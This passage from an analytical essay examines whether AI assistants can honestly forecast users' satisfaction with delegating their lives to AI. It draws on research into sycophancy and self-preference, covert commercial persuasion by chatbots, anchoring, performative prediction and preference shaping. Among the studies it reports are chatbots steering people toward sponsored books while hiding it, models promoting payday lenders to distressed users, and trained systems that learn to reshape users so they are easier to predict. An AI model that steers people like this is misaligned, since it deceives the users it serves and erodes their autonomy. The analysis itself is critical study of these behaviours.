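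*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) comes closer to that question, but its results are less consistent. In mid-2024 the researchers asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm for each of 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. Every model rated the human higher on average. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by a human and ten by an algorithm, and asked them to bet on one of the two. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the algorithm was the better one in half of the trials. Most of the models now favoured the algorithm. When the task was to predict students' performance, they bet on it 70% of the time.

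An assistant that talks modestly about AI could therefore still favour AI when it makes a choice. But when Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments with newer models in January 2026, the average difference in stated trust was close to zero, and the models rated the algorithm higher more often than before. The models mostly bet on the better predictor, with a small remaining preference for algorithms that was on the edge of statistical significance. Because the bias shrank and partly reversed within two years, a person cannot correct for it with a fixed discount.

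It is established that present systems exaggerate in their estimates about AI jobs and courses, but not that they generally prefer AI to human decision-makers. The causes are still conjecture. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest enthusiastic writing about AI in the training data, and instructions that tell a model it is an AI assistant. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) offers some support for the second, since it found that models favour whatever they identify as themselves. A forecast can also err in favour of delegation without any preference for AI. The models that gave too little weight to people's sense of control would have overrated a delegated life even if another person had been running it.

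### How well people resist a persuasive assistant

The discount in the table protects only a person who notices the forecaster's interest and allows for it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well people do this. In two experiments, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

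| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

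The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and they account for most of the low scores. Only 22% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any steering, but most of the books those 22% named were sponsored.

Conversation alone made little difference, as the neutral chatbot led hardly more people to choose a sponsored book than the search page did. Instructing the chatbot to persuade nearly tripled the share who chose one. Labels and an advance warning lowered that share by 5.7 points, which could easily have been chance. When the chatbot hid its purpose, it persuaded fewer people, but still many more than the search page or the neutral chatbot, which only listed sponsored books first, and fewer than one in six participants noticed any bias.

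Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar. About a third kept the book, and the share did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and why, and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and by a negligible 1.2 points with the search page. Most people who had kept a book that a chatbot talked them into choosing still chose to keep it.

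Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had created real conviction. But many participants may have been equally happy with a sponsored book or an unsponsored one, because the catalogue consisted of popular books and the sponsored ones were chosen at random. Most participants also preferred a dollar to any book, so this is a rough measure of how much they valued their choice. Either way, people who approve of a choice afterwards may have been steered into it, so a company could point to thousands of contented customers whether or not its forecasts had been honest.

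Almost all the chatbots praised the sponsored books, but people chose a sponsored book more often when the chatbot had raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly. The models chose their own tactics, so this is only a correlation. It suggests that someone given forecasts of 8 for the delegated life and 7 for the self-run life should examine the 7 at least as closely as the 8. An assistant that describes the pleasures of delegating in detail but gives the self-run life one dull sentence may have underrated the self-run life without exaggerating the delegated one.

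A book is a small purchase, and people would presumably think harder about three years of their life. But their assistant would have read years of their messages, whereas these chatbots had talked with their users for a few minutes.

### Disclosure and independent forecasts

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Someone who doesn't know that the assistant's maker profits from delegation may treat its forecast as honest and believe 80% where they should believe 54%. Disclosure is therefore worth having, but the labels on the books show that people may do little with it. People also can't work out how much to discount the forecast from a notice that the company earns money if they delegate. The company would have to disclose how often it had predicted approval for customers who later did not approve.

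Disclosure by the model has similar limits. In the career experiment, most models mentioned a possible bias in fewer than 1% of cases. Claude Fable 5 mentioned one in more than half of its answers when the job offer came from Anthropic, but its answers still leaned towards Anthropic on average. So and Imas found that adding a general statement about conflicts of interest to a model's instructions did not remove its tilt towards the supervisor either.

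Hiding the interest from the model can work better. In another of Betley and colleagues' tests, coding agents graded answers labelled with the names of different AI models. The agents favoured some names over others, although a single model had written all the answers. When the researchers told the agents to load only the questions and answers, the bias disappeared. A person asking for a forecast could likewise describe the proposed arrangement without naming the product or its maker. But hiding that an AI would run it would change the question, because being managed by a person is a different life.

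Maier and colleagues found another easy defence. When users first asked for a neutral table comparing the flights, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% among the open models and to zero for the two from OpenAI. The table worked because it put the prices side by side. A person choosing between two lives could also ask for a table, listing hours of free time, costs and the decisions they would give up. But its satisfaction ratings for the two lives would be the forecast itself, and the person would have no independent figures to check them against. The defence is also of little use to someone who isn't comparing products. In a separate test, the two OpenAI models promoted payday lenders to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials.

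Salvi and colleagues suggest requiring companies to separate recommendations from commercial aims. A thorough way to do this would be to use an outside forecaster with no stake in the answer. The person would need to pay it the same fee whatever it predicted, since a commission on each new customer would bring the conflict back. A rival AI company would be unsuitable because, although it might be frank about this assistant's faults, it has the same interest in people delegating to some assistant.

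An independent forecaster that used the same language models would still have the other two sources of bias, the models' sycophancy and whatever preference they have for AI. It would also need to know how earlier customers had fared, and the company that sells the assistant holds those records. If the company doesn't share them, the person might have to choose between a well-informed forecaster with an interest in the answer and an impartial one with little evidence. By the measure used in the table, the impartial one is better if its likelihood ratio is above 1.19, which is a low threshold.

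### A duty to act in the user's interest

Doctors, lawyers and investment advisers often owe their clients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the client's interest. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, notes that conversational AI currently owes its users no such duty, and argues that it should if companies design it to behave like an adviser. The assistant would then have to disclose conflicts of interest, and sometimes decline to answer because of them. Erickson accepts that a tool cannot owe anyone loyalty, and would place the duty on the companies that make and run it.

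On Lange's account, a developer with a duty of loyalty would breach it by making a conflicted judgement, even if the judgement did no harm, just as a trustee who puts the trust's money into their own business is in breach even if the business thrives. This rule suits preference forecasts well because a customer can hardly prove that they would have been happier had they declined, but they might be able to prove that the team responsible for sales had also chosen how to make the forecast.

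Under Lange's scheme, a developer must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. Otherwise, the developer must neutralise the conflict, for example by separating the teams responsible for customer retention from those that decide how the assistant behaves, and by letting outsiders review the training. If neither is possible, the developer must stop the activity. For a company that sells delegation, this last step could mean that it may sell the assistant but not forecast how much a customer will like it.

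Lange also derives a duty of care, which obliges a developer to find out what it could reasonably know about harm to its users. A company under that duty could not ignore evidence that sycophancy or a preference for AI made its forecasts too optimistic. The duty therefore covers unintended biases, which disclosure and independence mostly miss.

Lange cites serious objections by the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen, who doubted earlier proposals to treat online platforms as fiduciaries. They argued that the conflict of interest is part of how such companies make money, that courts could not enforce the duty across so many users, and that the fiduciary label might displace stronger measures. Lange answers by limiting the duty to long-term assistants and by offering it as an addition to regulation. Neither change does much to solve the enforcement problem. Even a partly effective duty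 would help, though. If it cut the share of warnings that a company suppresses from three-quarters to one-quarter, a prediction of approval would raise even odds to 68% instead of 54%.

### Does a company's reputation keep it honest?

Defenders of the companies can reply that a firm hoping to manage people's affairs for decades depends on their trust. Customers who were promised an 8 and ended up at 4 would leave, complain and warn their friends, so the firm has reason to forecast honestly even if no law requires it. Crawford and Sobel's model leaves out this incentive because its expert gives advice only once.

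The reply is a good one where customers find out quickly that a forecast was wrong and can easily go elsewhere. A weather service that always promised sunshine would lose its audience within weeks. But customers need three years to find out that a forecast about a delegated life was wrong, and by then the company has collected three years of fees and the managers who approved the forecast may have left. A disappointed customer cannot tell whether the company misled them or they were in the minority that even an honest forecaster gets wrong. They may also stay because leaving is hard, and other people will mistake their staying for satisfaction.

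Steering also harms a company's reputation only if people discover it. Participants whom a chatbot had talked into a sponsored book kept it as often as anyone else until the researchers told them what had happened, so a bookseller using such a chatbot would have seen no drop in satisfaction to discourage it. Reputation is an even weaker deterrent if the company can shape its customers until they fit the forecast.

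Reputation would matter more if the company published its results. Economists distinguish claims that others can't check, as in Sobel and Crawford's model, from disclosures that they can. In models of disclosure, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces to the economists Grossman and Milgrom, a seller can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Buyers then have reason to treat silence as bad news, because a seller with a good record would want to show it. A few hundred forecasts would be enough to distinguish the two forecasters in the table, since about 80% of the people who heard "you will approve" from the honest one would approve, against 54% for the other. An outsider would have to check that the company had counted the customers who left. Once three years of results exist, a company that could publish them but doesn't gives the person a reason to use the lower figure.

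## Whether announcing the forecast changes the preference

A record of past forecasts and their results would help a customer judge whether a company forecasts honestly. But the people in that record had heard their own forecasts. Someone who has expected for three years to rate their life 8 may give a rating closer to 8 than they would have if the assistant had told them nothing. A forecast is self-fulfilling if it comes true partly because someone announced it or acted on it. This can happen even when the company is honest and the assistant manages everyone's affairs the same way whatever it predicted.

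### What an announcement can change

Telling a person a forecast can change whether they choose the option, how much they like it afterwards, or only the rating they report.

| What changes | Example | How an experiment could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The choice | Someone who was going to decline hears "8" and accepts | Compare the choices of people who hear different forecasts |
| The liking | Someone who expects to enjoy their free afternoons plans them better, and does enjoy them | Compare how people feel from day to day, or what they would give up to keep the arrangement |
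| The report | Someone who can't decide between 6 and 8 remembers the forecast and says 8 | Show the number only after the experience is over, and see whether ratings still move |

If the forecast makes a person like their life more, they gain something real, as a patient does when a sugar pill eases their pain. If it changes only what they report, they rate their life 7 instead of 6 without liking it any more, which benefits only the forecaster. A forecast that changes their choice may help or harm them, depending on how the delegated life turns out. It also affects whose ratings are recorded, because only people who accept the offer can later report how they liked the delegated life.

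### False predictions about television programmes

The clearest evidence is about the preferences people report, and it comes from research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products by predicting how each user would rate them. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius et al., 2013) describes three laboratory experiments that tested whether a false prediction would change people's own ratings.

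In the first experiment, about 200 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of 5. Some first read that a recommender system predicted they would give it 4.5, and others read that it predicted 1.5. The researchers had invented both numbers. Viewers who saw the high number before watching gave the episode 3.48 on average, those who saw the low number gave it 2.78, and those who saw no number gave it 3.22.

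The second experiment used a working recommender system, which chose a programme for each viewer and predicted their rating. The researchers showed viewers either the real prediction or a number 1.5 points above or below it. On average, viewers who saw the higher number rated their programme 0.40 points above the real prediction, and those who saw the lower number rated theirs 0.12 points below it. Ratings were almost the same whether viewers saw the real prediction or no prediction.

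In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes while seeing predictions that the researchers had shifted by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Each point of shift moved the ratings by about 0.35 points, and the effect was roughly linear. In the television experiments, each point of shift moved the ratings by 0.23 and 0.17 points. Some people followed the displayed number closely, while a few moved slightly away from it.

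This is anchoring, in which seeing a number shifts people's later judgements toward it. At least part of the effect must be on the ratings people report rather than their enjoyment, because some viewers in the first experiment saw the number only after the episode, when it could no longer change how much they had laughed. Their ratings still differed by about half a point depending on which number they saw. Dan Cosley and colleagues had found something similar in 2003, when they asked people to rate again some films they had already seen. When people were shown a prediction one point above or below their original rating, their new ratings shifted toward it. Seeing the number beforehand might also change enjoyment, but with about 30 viewers in each group, the television experiment could easily have missed such a change.

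The way a system presents its prediction also affects how much it biases people's ratings. When the researchers described the recommender as an early version making a tentative guess, the high and low numbers no longer produced a statistically significant difference. In later experiments, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, found that graphical displays biased ratings less than numerical ones, though no design removed the bias. Part of the bias arose because the prediction and the rating used the same kind of scale, which makes it easy to carry a number over from one to the other.

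The assistant's forecast has most of the features that strengthen anchoring. It is a number out of 10, it comes from a system the customer trusts enough to run their affairs, and the customer later gives their own rating on the same scale. The main difference is that the viewers gave their ratings within an hour of seeing the number, whereas a customer has three years to forget it, unless the company reminds them.

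### Overselling a language model

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with a language model that forecasts what its user will like. The closest recent study varied what people were told about the model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six models for three tasks: producing an image, writing a job application message, and inventing funny acronyms. Beforehand, each person read a page describing a model of the same family. A third read an accurate description of the model they would use, another third read about a better model, and the rest read about a worse one.

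Before starting, people who had read the inflated description expected more of the model, rating its intelligence 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among people whose description undersold it. After the three tasks, the first group's opinion had fallen and the second group's had risen, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The quality of people's work depended on the model they had actually used, not on the description.

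The description also changed how people worked. On the acronym task, people with an oversold model sent short, rapid commands, and their submissions were about twice as close to the model's own wording. People with an undersold model wrote longer messages and collaborated more. So announcing a forecast may change people's experience as well as what they report, because people who expect a lot from an assistant use it differently. Someone told "8" might delegate more in the first month than someone told "5".

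The narrowing gap is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that experience can weaken an expectation. But the study lasted only one session, and nobody knows whether three years would remove the rest of the effect. It also measured opinions of a tool, and people can check those against the tool's work more easily than they can check a rating of their whole life.

### Scores that people come to match

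A forecast can also change what people do when their own money is at stake. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, tested this with an investment game. An investor may give 10 units to a borrower, who then receives 30 and can return any amount, including nothing. A machine-learning model predicted from borrowers' questionnaire answers whether they would return more than 10, enough to give the investor a profit.

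Before revealing the model's prediction, the researchers asked borrowers how much they would repay under each of the two possible predictions. They then paid everyone according to the answer that applied. Borrowers who heard nothing about a prediction repaid 12.15 units on average. Borrowers who knew that the investor had seen a prediction repaid 13.45 if it was favourable, and 9.13 if it was unfavourable and the investor had invested anyway.

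Some of this movement was a response to the investor having seen the prediction. Borrowers seem to have reasoned that an investor who ignored a bad prediction could not be expecting much back. But repayments also shifted, to 13.22 and 10.45, when borrowers knew that the investor had not seen the prediction, though the evidence for these shifts is weaker. Borrowers' beliefs about what the investor expected moved in the same direction as their repayments, which fits the idea that they took the prediction as a hint about how people like them ought to behave.

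Predictions changed repayments mainly when they were wrong about the borrower. Bauer and Gill used a survey question about returning favours to judge which borrowers were inclined to repay. Among those who were, an unfavourable prediction that the investor had seen cut the average repayment from 13.73 to 9.49. Among those who were not, a favourable one raised it from 9.41 to 12.46. Predictions that matched a borrower's inclination had no significant effect. As a result, the same model's measured accuracy was 19.4% higher when borrowers knew about the prediction than when they did not.

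The experiment shows that behaviour changed, but not whether liking did. Each borrower also considered both predictions side by side, which may have encouraged them to answer differently. Still, the same mechanism could operate in a delegated life. A customer who has been told they will be content may take this to be how a sensible customer feels, and blame their own dissatisfaction on not having adjusted yet.

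### Conversations with an artificial future self

Other experiments have looked at choices. In *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2025) asked 759 people about recommended films. People were more inclined to watch a film when a language model had tailored the explanation to them than when the explanation was generic. A similar method can also sway people who are considering a career.

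In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who were undecided between two options for the coming year, such as applying to law school or to medical school. Most of them spent seven to ten minutes talking to one or more animated portraits of themselves aged by thirty years, which spoke in a copy of their own voice. Each portrait spoke as if it had taken one of the options and described how life had gone. A control group thought the decision over in their usual way.

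| Future selves the person met | Change measured | With future selves | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the one who took option A | Switched to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| Only the one who took option B | Switched to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| One for each option | Switched in either direction | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| One for each option, and one for an option the system invented | Chose an option other than A or B | 20.0% | 2.7% |

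The invented option drew on what the person had written about their goals. Someone choosing between medicine and engineering might meet a future self who had become a professor of bioengineering. After a few minutes, a fifth of the people in that group preferred a path they had not listed an hour earlier.

The paper's abstract calls the shift towards the presented option significant for a single future self, but the reported p-values are 0.068 and 0.054, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-values for the other two comparisons, 0.015 and 0.019, correspond to one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. Two-sided tests on the same figures give about 0.03 for each, so these two results remain significant, although they come from groups of about 40 people.

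Poonsiriwong and colleagues instructed the language model behind the portraits to describe how each path could turn out well. So the experiment shows that a vivid account of a good future can influence people, but not that they respond to a sound forecast. About a third of the people who met two future selves changed their minds after hearing two favorable accounts. Some may have done so because they thought more carefully about the choice. The control group had no conversation, so conversation alone could explain part of the difference.

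The researchers recorded people's preferences immediately afterwards, but not what they later did or how they liked it. People who had changed their minds also reported weaker intentions to follow through. An assistant that presented its forecast of 8 as a conversation with a contented older self would probably persuade some people, but this study doesn't show whether they would later be glad.

### Choosing in the shadow of a prediction

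People in these experiments knew what the system predicted about them, but Naito and Shirado (2026) found in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* that a prediction can alter a choice even when its content is secret. They adapted Newcomb's problem, a puzzle the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969.

In their version, box A always holds $1, and you may take both boxes or only box B. Before you choose, an AI system predicts what you will do. Box B holds $3 if the system predicted that you would take only box B, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. The contents are fixed by the time you choose. The argument for taking both boxes is that you will get a dollar more whatever box B holds. The argument for taking only box B is that people who do so tend to find it full.

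The second argument supports taking box B alone only if the system is right more than two-thirds of the time. If it is right with probability q, people who take only box B get $3q on average, and people who take both get $(4 − 3q).

In the first of four studies, 41% of people gave up the guaranteed dollar when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In a larger study, 42% to 45% did so with an AI and 15.3% with a random device. The AI had not predicted anything, and the researchers did not tell people how accurate it was. On average, people guessed that it was right about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, taking only box B would earn an average of $1.86 and taking both would earn $2.14, so the average guess did not justify giving up the dollar even by the second argument. People who took one box and people who took both had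 similar views of the AI's accuracy.

Human predictions have this effect too. When Naito and Shirado described everyday situations with the same structure, such as a job interview, a human expert's prediction influenced people somewhat more than an AI's did. The four studies had 1,305 participants in total, and the results concern what they chose, not how much they liked what they got.

The fourth study comes closest to showing how a system's record can improve while its predictions stay the same. Participants played the game for five rounds and saw the prediction after each one. For half of them, the system always predicted that they would take only box B, and for the other half, that they would take both. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds.

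Naito and Shirado call this pattern consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the payoffs explain much of it more simply. Almost all of the improvement in accuracy came from the half of participants for whom the system always predicted "both", so box B was always empty. Those who took only box B got nothing, which gave them a reason to switch to taking both. The prediction came true because it determined what people were paid. An assistant's forecast would determine what people receive only if the assistant acted on it. Under either explanation, an observer who saw only the rising accuracy would have concluded that the system was learning to predict people.

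### How the pull flatters a record

A short formula shows what announcement does to a forecaster's apparent accuracy. Let u be the rating that a person would report if they had heard no forecast, p the forecast they hear, and b the fraction of the distance from u to p that the announcement moves them. The rating they report is

r = u + b(p − u)

Suppose someone would have rated their delegated life 6, but the assistant tells them it forecasts an 8. If b, the pull of the forecast, is 0.5, they report 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 7. The forecast appears to be off by one point, although it was off by two from the rating they would otherwise have given. In general, the visible error, p − r, equals (1 − b)(p − u), so announcing the forecast shrinks every error by the same proportion. With the pull of 0.35 from the experiment on jokes, a two-point error would look like 1.3 points.

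An outsider who knew b could undo the distortion, but they can't work out b from a record of announced forecasts. Every row of this table would leave the same entry in the company's files, a forecast of 8 and a result of 7.

| Pull of the announcement (b) | Rating without a forecast (u) | Rating after hearing "8" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 7 |

Adding more customers does not help measure how hearing a forecast changes preferences if all of them heard their forecasts. The laboratory experiments could measure this effect only because the researchers deliberately altered the numbers they showed people.

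The pull can also hide which life is better. Suppose similar people who heard no forecasts would rate the delegated life 6 and a life they ran themselves 7. The assistant announces forecasts of 8 for the delegated life and 7 for the self-run one, and b is again 0.5. Those who delegate and those who decline then both report 7, which hides the one-point lead the self-run life would have had without the announcements.

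The formula is a simplification. The experiments tested shifts of up to a point and a half on a five-point scale, and people may not believe a more extreme forecast. The pull could also fade over three years, which would leave the forecasts' record nearly accurate. It could even be negative. Someone who would have said 6 might be so disappointed after a forecast of 8 that they say 5.5, and the forecast would then appear to be off by 2.5 points instead of 2.

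There is also reason to expect the pull to grow, because viewers followed the prediction more closely when they thought the system was reliable. If the same holds here, customers will trust the forecasts of a company with an impressive record, their ratings will move further towards those forecasts, and the record will become more impressive even if the forecasting does not improve.

*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) partly avoids this problem for films. It studied members of the film-rating site MovieLens who had guessed how they would rate films they said they had not seen. Their guesses correlated at 0.69 with the ratings they later gave. Making a guess might have influenced the later rating, but some members had already rated the film years earlier, although they now reported it as unseen. Their guesses correlated at 0.67 with those old ratings, which the guesses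 could not have influenced. Because the two correlations are so close, influence probably explains little of the agreement, unless members half remembered the old films.

In the same study, the members' guesses were more accurate than the machines' predictions. The site's own predictions had a correlation of 0.34 with later ratings, and the recommenders that Chen and colleagues trained reached 0.54 to 0.59. But on the old films, which many people had rated, the machines' predictions were at least as accurate as the members' guesses. Nobody could apply the check to delegation, because a person who has never delegated their life has no old rating of it.

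### Two forecasts that would both come true

In the anchoring formula, the forecast can still be right or wrong. As long as b is below 1, the only forecast with no error is u, the rating the person would have given without hearing the forecast. For people whose responses don't follow this formula, more than one forecast might turn out to be correct.

Suppose someone will rate their life delegated to AI at 8 if the assistant forecasts an 8, and at 2 if it forecasts a 2. If they expect to thrive, they fill their free time with friends and music and forgive the assistant's early mistakes. If they expect to be miserable, they check every decision, notice every fault and resent having agreed. Either forecast would be exactly right. They might have given a rating of 5 if they had heard no forecast, but no one could learn that from either forecast.

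On a graph of the reported rating against the forecast, a forecast is exactly right wherever the curve meets the diagonal, the line where rating and forecast are equal. The anchoring formula gives a straight line that meets the diagonal once. This person's curve is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so it meets the diagonal at 2, at 8 and once in between.

No experiment has found a response this strong in ratings of a life, and the pulls measured in the laboratory were far below 1. But Bauer and Gill's borrowers come close to an actual case. The same people repaid 13.45 units on average after a prediction that they would repay more than 10, and 9.13 after a prediction that they would repay 10 or less. Both predictions came true on average, but the averages don't show how many individual borrowers moved from one side of 10 to the other.

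This differs from being content either way, where a person approves of whichever life they end up living. Here the arrangement is the same in both cases and only the assistant's forecast differs. Either forecast would prove accurate if announced, so accuracy gives the assistant no reason to prefer one. If it says "high" because a contented customer is better off, it is using the forecast to make the person content. The person might well want that, but they asked for information about how their life would go, and the forecast is partly a cause of how it goes.

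### Performative prediction

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), computer scientist Juan Perdomo and colleagues set out a general theory of forecasts that affect what they forecast. In ordinary machine learning, the data stay the same whatever the model predicts, but in their setting people respond to the model, so using it changes the data on which it will next be judged. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, which means that retraining it on those data would give the same model back.

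Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people's responses to its predictions are weak enough and the measure of error meets certain conditions. The anchoring formula illustrates this. Suppose the assistant tells people who would have said 6 that they will say 8, and they report 7. After retraining on those reports, it tells the next group 7, and they report 6.5. The third group hears 6.5 and reports 6.25. The forecasts approach 6, the answer these people would have given without a forecast.

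This counts in favour of a company that keeps correcting its forecasts. If everyone responded as the formula says, only a record with no average error would reveal the underlying rating. If b were 0.9, an average error of 0.2 points would mean the forecasts missed the underlying rating by an average of 2 points. For the person with two true forecasts, retraining would stop at 8 if the first forecast had been optimistic and at 2 if it had been pessimistic. The record would be perfect either way, even though the verdict depended on the first forecast.

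Researchers later studied how to reward forecasters whose forecasts affect the outcome. When a forecast has no such effect, proper scoring rules give forecasters the best expected score for stating the probability they believe. The Brier score, for example, penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues showed in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that such rules generally fail to reward honesty when the forecast affects the outcome.

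Suppose 60% of a group would approve of delegating if they heard no forecast, and that announcing a probability moves the share who approve halfway towards it. If an assistant announces 60%, it will be right, and its average penalty, measured as squared error, will be 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it announces 100%, the share who approve rises to 80%. The penalty is then 0 for each of them and 1 for each of the others, which averages 0.20. The assistant therefore gets a better score by announcing 100%, even when it correctly predicts that only 80% will approve. A neutral forecaster with no subscriptions to sell would have the same incentive if it were rewarded for its score.

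Oesterheld and colleagues found a partial remedy for forecasts with only two possible outcomes, such as approving and not approving. If the forecast has limited influence on the outcome, one can design a scoring rule under which the best announcement is as close as one likes to a forecast that stays accurate after people hear it. They proved that no scoring rule can do this in general for more than two outcomes, as when the assistant gives a probability for each rating from 0 to 10.

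Even where the remedy works, it rewards forecasts that are true after they are announced. If a person would come to match whichever forecast they heard, either "high" or "low" would count as correct. A good record among people who heard their forecasts therefore does not show what they would have valued otherwise. Finding that out would require comparing them with similar people whose forecasts the company made but did not disclose to them.

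## When the forecaster can produce the approval it predicts

An assistant that runs someone's life can make its forecast come true even if that person never hears it. It decides which invitations reach them, how they spend their evenings, and which other ways of living they hear about. Comparing customers who heard their forecasts with customers who did not would miss this influence, because the assistant runs the lives of both groups. The danger is preference shaping, which means changing what a person wants rather than serving what they already want.

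### Narrowing a person's tastes

Suppose a woman who has delegated her life to an AI assistant likes the theatre, long walks and arguing with friends over dinner. These tastes are hard to satisfy, since some plays disappoint and friends sometimes cancel. If the assistant serves them well, she rates her life 6 out of 10 each year. The assistant could instead fill her evenings with a few things it can supply reliably, such as undemanding television and meals from the same three kitchens. She would rate the first year 3. By the end of that year, though, she would have lost touch with her theatre friends and stopped missing the plays, and she would rate each later year 9.

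Over n years, her ratings total 6n if the system serves her present tastes and 3 + 9(n − 1) if it narrows them. The totals are equal after two years, and after three years narrowing leads by 21 to 18. Even if she rated the first year 0, narrowing would lead from the fourth year on. A system rewarded only for her rating at the end of the third year would receive 9 for narrowing her tastes and 6 for serving them as they are.

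Rewarding the assistant for accurate forecasts does not remove the problem, because it can make its forecasts more accurate by making the woman more predictable. Suppose that while her tastes are varied, her rating is equally likely to be 4, 6 or 8, depending on the plays and the friends. The best forecast is 6, with an average squared error of about 2.7. Once she wants only what the assistant can supply, she says 9 every year, and a forecast of 9 has no error. If accuracy were the only goal, the assistant would do just as well by making her so reliably miserable that she gave the same low rating every year.

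### How training could find the shortcut

A forecaster can produce the approval it predicts without anyone intending it to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score either by getting better at prediction or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict.

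In the simplest test, a program repeatedly predicted two random numbers. The best guess for each was zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable in the next round, which reduced later errors. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not learn this shortcut. The researchers then trained several programs side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many of these programs learned to guess wrong on the first number to make the second easier to predict.

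A company could similarly try out several versions of an assistant and keep whichever had the best record after a year. In a simulated news recommender, this kind of selection made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of drift into the simulation, so it shows that a training method can exploit drift, but not how easily real readers' interests change. They also tried moving the programs between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. That worked in the simple tests but failed in the simulated recommender.

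Another precaution is to settle how the assistant will behave before asking for the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a forecast does not affect its own outcome if it is conditional on everything through which it could have done so. Climate scientists make conditional forecasts when they predict temperatures for each of several levels of pollution. A company could write down two or three policies for running the woman's life, including how many outside invitations she will see, and forecast her rating under each. The assistant could not then make a forecast come true by changing how she spends her evenings.

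However, a written policy would cover only a few of the thousands of small choices an assistant makes. Writing the policy down also wouldn't make it a good one, since a forecast of "9 if we narrow your tastes" would still be correct.

### Which preferences should the assistant serve?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked what a system should maximise when it can change the person it serves. The standard model of such a system has states of the world s, actions a, a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each new state, and one fixed reward function that scores the results. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The rule for what happens next becomes

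T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where s′ and θ′ are the new states of the world and the person. An action can therefore change the person as well as their surroundings. The reward function R_θ changes with θ, so the same evening of television can score 3 with the woman's present tastes and 9 with her later ones.

If one policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach, the system should follow it. Usually no such policy exists, so someone has to decide which states' standards count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding.

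| What the system maximises | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Real-time reward: judge each moment by the preferences the person has then | It pays to change the person if the gain lasts long enough |
| Final reward: judge the whole period by the preferences they end up with | Earlier objections count for nothing, so influence is even more attractive |
| Initial reward: judge the whole period by the preferences they start with | The system may lock those preferences in, or make the person's later self miserable |
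| Natural-shifts reward: judge by the preferences they would have developed without the system | The system gives up on helping them develop better ones, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward: maximise real-time reward, but leave preferences to develop as they would have anyway | Often little is left for the system to do |
| Myopic reward: maximise only the immediate reward | Some harmful influence pays off at once, and the system cannot plan |
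| Privileged reward: judge by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD: allow only policies that every possible version of the person finds at least as good as inaction, and pick one that no other allowed policy improves on | Inaction may be the only policy allowed |

Recommenders that learn to maximise clicks over time resemble the first row. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. His first exposure to conspiracy theories scores −100 because he does not want it. Once he believes them, each further exposure scores +100, so the total score from converting him is positive from the third step.

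They also prove a general result for a simple case in which one action permanently changes a person's preferences. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will make the change. The woman's case meets this condition, because 9 is higher than 6.

The second row resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers after reading them. A company that trained its assistant on ratings customers gave after three years would also be using final reward. That is worrying because the assistant is also forecasting how a customer will rate it after three years.

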